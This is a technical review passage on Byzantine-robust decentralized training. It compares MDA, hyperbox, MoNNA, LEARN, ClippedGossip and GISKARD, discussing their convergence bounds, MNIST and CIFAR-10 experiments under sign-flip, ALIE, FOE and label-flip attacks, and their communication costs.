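If δ is well below 1, the bound on the average squared gradient in long runs is of order ζ²/γ² with one gossip round per iteration. With about 1/γ rounds per iteration, up to logarithmic factors, the bound drops to order δζ²/γ. Extra rounds therefore seem to help a lot, especially when faults are rare.

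The difference probably comes from MoNNA's loose constants. The simpler calculation for long runs with momentum gave a limit of λζ²/(1 − √α)². Inserting the values for a single round gives at most

4δζ² / (γ(1 − δ)²),

which has the same order as the published bound for many rounds. It also matches the order of the bound for ClippedGossip, because δ itself contains a factor 1/μ₂. For two groups of 50 with one faulty neighbour per worker and ρ = 2, δ is 0.08, γ is 0.5, and the limit is 0.76ζ².

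## How have these methods performed in experiments?

Most published experiments train small image classifiers with 7 to 26 workers. Some methods still make training progress under attacks that stop others from making any. But in these attacks each faulty worker sends the same false vector to everyone, so the tests leave out the conflicting messages that agreement protocols are meant to handle.

### Ten workers, one or two of them faulty

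In their 2025 paper on agreement algorithms, Cambus and colleagues trained a three-layer network on MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits. The faulty workers used a sign-flip attack, in which they computed their gradients correctly but sent them with the opposite sign. Cambus and colleagues also announce tests with crashed workers but report results only for sign flips.

They divided the images among ten workers in three ways. In the first split, all workers had similar data. In the second, most workers had 10% of each digit's images, but one had 5% and another 15%. In the third, each worker had at most two digits. The table gives the accuracy on MNIST, where guessing would get about 10%.

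| Rule | Server, mild differences, 1 faulty | No server, mild differences, 1 faulty | No server, mild differences, 2 faulty | Server, two digits each, 2 faulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MDA | over 91% | did not converge | did not converge | did not converge |
| Hyperbox, average | over 91% | did not converge | did not converge | 57% |
| Geometric median of the tightest group | over 91% | 77.8% | 65%, unstable | highest of all, unstable |
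| Hyperbox, geometric median | over 91% | 78.8% | 62% | 57% |

The averaging rules' failure without a server is surprising, because a sign flip is a weak attack. If ten workers have the same gradient g, even the plain average is 0.8g when one worker reverses its gradient and 0.6g when two do. Training should slow down but still move in the right direction.

Agreement should also have been easy in this test. If the network is synchronous and every worker sends one vector to everyone, all honest workers hold the same ten vectors and compute the same result in a single round, just as a server would. Yet Cambus and colleagues observed that some workers' models learned well and others did not, so something else must have made the models differ. The workers may have started from different parameters, or the cause may be the number of agreement rounds, log t, which is zero in the first iteration.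 Such differences remain when workers don't agree on parameters, so the failure is probably evidence against omitting parameter agreement rather than against MDA.

The median of the tightest group did well although it has no convergence guarantee. With one faulty worker it came within a point of the hyperbox median, and with two it was three points ahead. Cambus and colleagues conclude that training can converge even if the agreement procedure within an iteration does not. But the faulty workers in this test sent a sign flip to everyone, rather than sending to only some honest workers as in their counterexample, so the test is weak evidence about whether the missing guarantee matters.

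Differences between the workers' data reduced accuracy more than the choice between the two medians did. Without a server, both the averaging rules and the median rules failed when each worker had data for only two digits. This contradicts the claim in the paper's summary that the hyperbox median reached over 78% accuracy in all settings with one faulty worker.

The server tests also included Krum, which selects the single vector closest to its nearest neighbours, and Multi-Krum, which here averages three such vectors. With two digits per worker and two faulty workers, Krum reached only 30% and Multi-Krum 39%. One worker's gradient, or the average of three, covers too few digits to represent the whole group. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the gap was smaller: Krum reached 55%, Multi-Krum 64% and the other four rules over 67%.

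### More faults with a trusted server

In their 2025 centroid paper, Cambus and colleagues compared MDA with the hyperbox rule for averages on MNIST. They again used ten workers and sign-flip attacks, but with up to three faulty workers and a trusted server throughout. When the workers had similar data, both rules exceeded 90% accuracy even with three faulty workers. When the data differed mildly between workers and more than one was faulty, accuracy fell by about two percentage points, and with three faulty workers MDA's accuracy sometimes jumped by up to seven points.

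With two digits per worker, the results depended strongly on the number of faults:

| Faulty workers | MDA | Hyperbox, average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82% | 76% |
| 2 | unstable | 57% |
| 3 | did not converge | did not converge |

This pattern fits the theory. The lower bound on the squared gradient, f/(n − 2f) · ζ², rises from 0.125ζ² with one fault to 0.75ζ² with three, and ζ² is large when workers have different digits. No rule could do much better under the worst attack, but a sign flip is not the worst attack, so a different rule might have worked here.

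A third rule moves to the centre of the smallest ball around all the candidate averages and achieves the best possible approximation factor. Even without faults or differences in the data, it needed 40,000 iterations to pass 77% accuracy, far more than the other two. A good approximation in each iteration therefore does not guarantee fast training.

Cambus and colleagues also tested a version in which workers send parameters instead of gradients. Without faults, MDA and the hyperbox rule both exceeded 97% accuracy. A single sign-flipping worker made MDA fail and sharply lowered the hyperbox rule's accuracy, even though all workers had similar data.

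The theory does not explain MDA's failure. If the faulty worker reversed all its parameters, its vector would be far from the others, and MDA would discard it. If it reversed only its latest step, MDA could keep its vector, but averaging the nine vectors would still give about 7/9 of the normal progress. Some other feature of the experiment may be responsible.

This is the only one of these studies that plots a spread, the diameter of the honest gradients. When the workers' data differed mildly and one worker was faulty, the diameter stayed roughly constant while the model learned. When each worker had only two digits and three workers were faulty, the diameter fell towards zero although training failed, possibly because the network had reached parameters where all workers' gradients were close to zero. A shrinking gradient spread therefore does not show that training is succeeding.

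### What agreement costs when nobody attacks

The first tests of LEARN, in 2021, measured speed rather than resistance to attacks. El-Mhamdi and colleagues configured their algorithms to tolerate one faulty worker, but every worker behaved honestly. They compared the algorithms' updates per second with those of plain averaging without a server.

On ten machines training ResNets, a family of image-recognition networks, the MDA version for identically distributed data was at most 1.7 times slower than plain averaging. The paper's figure for the slowdown of the version that allows differently distributed data is "almost the triple", which could mean a factor of about 3 or about 5. RB-TM, which uses several exchanges per round, was more than ten times slower, and allowing differently distributed data doubled its slowdown.

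Two much smaller models slowed down more than the ResNets. With plain averaging, a small model leaves most of the network bandwidth unused, so the extra agreement rounds introduce congestion. A large model already fills the connection when workers exchange vectors once, so its slowdown is only proportional to the extra traffic.

These figures may understate the slowdown in long runs. The published formula gives 16 agreement rounds at iteration 1,000, while plain averaging needs one exchange. If communication takes most of the time, the slowdown should approach a factor of 16. The measured values are closer to what the formula implies for the first few iterations, when LEARN needs only four or five rounds.

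In a separate test with seven workers, a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 had roughly the same learning curve per epoch as with plain averaging. The versions for identically distributed data did better than the others. The batch size was fixed at 100, whereas the convergence proof requires it to grow.

### Four attacks on MoNNA and its rivals

In 2023, Farhadkhani and colleagues tested MoNNA against much stronger attacks. They trained one network on CIFAR-10 with 16 workers, three of them faulty, and another on MNIST with 26 workers, five of them faulty. The workers' data differed moderately, and they repeated every run with five random seeds.

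In each iteration, all the faulty workers send the same vector, which they compute from the honest workers' parameters:

- **A little is enough (ALIE)** shifts the honest average by a multiple of the standard deviation in each coordinate, so that the false vector looks like an ordinary outlier.
- **Fall of empires (FOE)** multiplies the honest average by a factor that the attackers choose by trying many values.
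- **Sign-flipping (SF)** reverses the sign of the honest average.
- **Label-flipping (LF)** sends the average parameters that the honest workers would have reached with wrong labels, for example with every 0 labelled as a 9.

The experiments simulate an asynchronous network by giving every honest worker the three faulty vectors first, then nine of the other 12 honest vectors, chosen at random. MoNNA uses one agreement round per iteration and momentum with β = 0.99.

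The table gives final accuracy on CIFAR-10. It also includes a trimmed mean with the same momentum, and MoNNA's nearest-neighbour averaging without momentum.

| Method | ALIE | FOE | SF | LF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoNNA | about 75% | about 75% | about 75% | about 75% |
| ClippedGossip | well below MoNNA | 10% | 10% | close to MoNNA |
| Trimmed mean with momentum | about 10% | 50% | 50% | about 10% |
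| Nearest-neighbour averaging without momentum | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| LEARN | about 10% | about 10% | about 10% | about 10% |
| BRIDGE | about 10% | about 10% | about 10% | about 10% |

MoNNA performed almost as well as training without faults, while LEARN and BRIDGE did no better than guessing. The results on MNIST were similar, with MoNNA reaching about 95% accuracy. LEARN and BRIDGE had done much better in earlier evaluations, but Farhadkhani and colleagues point out that those evaluations tested LEARN without any attack and BRIDGE only against random vectors.

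The choice of attack can change the ranking of methods. Under label-flipping, ClippedGossip matched MoNNA and did much better than the trimmed mean with momentum, but under sign-flipping it did worse than the trimmed mean. Farhadkhani and colleagues therefore recommend judging a method by its worst result across attacks.

On CIFAR-10, LEARN failed even though each worker computed 2,001,000 gradients, 20 times as many as with MoNNA. On MNIST, each worker computed 180,300 gradients with LEARN, 12 times as many as with MoNNA. LEARN's totals are higher because its batches grow during training, while MoNNA used 50 points per iteration on CIFAR-10 and 25 on MNIST.

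Yet LEARN probably still had more noise. Momentum with β = 0.99 and batches of 50 can reduce noise as much as a batch of about 9,950 points, whereas LEARN's largest batch on CIFAR-10 had 2,000. LEARN also started with a batch of one data point, and the paper lists the same learning rate of 0.5 for all methods. A smaller rate or larger early batches might have helped, so the comparison does not prove that LEARN must fail under these attacks.

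The evidence for momentum is stronger because one comparison removed only momentum, and MoNNA's accuracy fell from about 75% to 10%. But momentum alone was not enough. The trimmed mean with momentum still failed under two of the attacks, and the geometric median with momentum did well under ALIE but poorly under the other three.

### Do the tests meet the conditions of the theorems?

The number of workers in a test often falls outside the range that the corresponding theorem covers.

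| Test | Workers and faults | Required by the theory | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEARN with MDA, 2021 | 7 or 10, f = 1 | n ≥ 6f + 1 | yes |
| MDA and hyperbox without a server, 2025 | 10, f = 1 or 2 | n > 3f for agreement with reliable broadcast | yes |
| MoNNA with one round, 2023 | 16, f = 3 | n ≥ 11f, or 33 workers | no |
| MoNNA with one round, 2023 | 26, f = 5 | n ≥ 11f, or 55 workers | no |
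| LEARN, 2023 | 16, f = 3 | 19 workers with MDA, 10 with RB-TM | only with RB-TM |

MoNNA has a theorem for n > 5f, which covers both of its tests because each has exactly 5f + 1 workers. But the theorem requires 41 agreement rounds per iteration for 26 workers, as already mentioned, and 24 for 16 workers, while the experiments used only one. With one round, the general bound on α for the smaller system is 8 · 3 · 13/10² = 3.12, so the theory does not rule out the mean-square spread tripling in each round. The largest distance between honest workers' parameters is still guaranteed to shrink, but only by a tenth.

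The learning rate and momentum do not fit the theorem well either. The theorem sets β² = 1 − 12ηL, so β = 0.99 and η = 0.5 give L ≈ 0.0033. The gradient could then change by at most 0.0033 per unit of distance between parameters, which is probably far too small a bound for a neural network.

MoNNA's success outside these limits suggests that they are stricter than necessary, at least for the four attacks tested. These experiments cannot show that the method withstands every attack with three faulty workers out of 16, which a worst-case theorem would guarantee.

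The experiments also barely test the central step of the theory. None of the three studies without a server reports the parameter spread. High accuracy on every honest worker would be indirect evidence that the copies stayed useful, but it would not show the contraction factor or how far the attackers moved the average. A more direct test would measure both in each agreement round, with and without broadcast, while faulty workers send different vectors to different recipients.

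### Larger models and larger networks

The models in these tests are small. The layers listed for the MoNNA networks add up to about 0.8 million parameters for CIFAR-10 and 0.18 million for MNIST. The largest model in any of the four studies is a ResNet with about 23 million parameters, which El-Mhamdi and colleagues used only to measure speed.

Communication would be a serious obstacle for much larger models. If a model has a billion four-byte parameters, one vector is 4 gigabytes. With 16 workers, MoNNA requires each worker to send 15 copies, or 60 gigabytes, in every iteration. At one gigabit per second, the upload takes eight minutes, so 2,000 iterations would take 11 days of uploading. The machines in the 2021 tests had two connections of ten gigabits per second each, much faster than most home internet connections.

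When the training data are public, workers can check each other's computations instead of only filtering the results, as they do in BTARD, a method Gorbunov and others published in 2022. Farhadkhani and colleagues note that, to leading order, BTARD needs no more gradients than training without faults, but it works only if fewer than a tenth of the workers are faulty. They left it out of their tests because it assumes that every worker can access all the data. Hospitals or banks that want to keep their records private could not use it.

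For very large networks, *GISKARD* (Touat, Sabater and colleagues, 2026) arranges the workers in a tree of small committees that jointly compute an approximate median of each parameter. The committees use secure multi-party computation, which lets them calculate with the workers' values without seeing them.

The protocol finds each median by repeated halving:

1. It announces a trial value in the middle of the current range.
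2. Each worker submits a 1 if its own parameter is at or below that value, and a 0 otherwise. The committees replace anything else by 0.
3. The committees add up the answers and include some random noise to protect privacy.
4. If the total is more than half the number of workers, the search continues in the lower half of the range. Otherwise it continues in the upper half.

For parameters between −1 and 1 and a precision of 0.001, this takes 11 steps. A faulty worker can change each count by at most one, however extreme its parameters are. All honest workers receive the same result, so they do not need approximate agreement to keep their parameters close to each other. However, the protocol requires a synchronous network, and the adversary must choose the faulty workers before the protocol starts.

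Touat and colleagues tested GISKARD on four datasets and with networks of up to a million participants. It tolerates faults in just under a quarter of the participants. Compared with the closest competing private protocol, it cut the largest amount of data any participant has to exchange by a factor of nearly a thousand, with similar robustness. By comparison, an all-to-all agreement round among a million workers would take about 10¹² messages.
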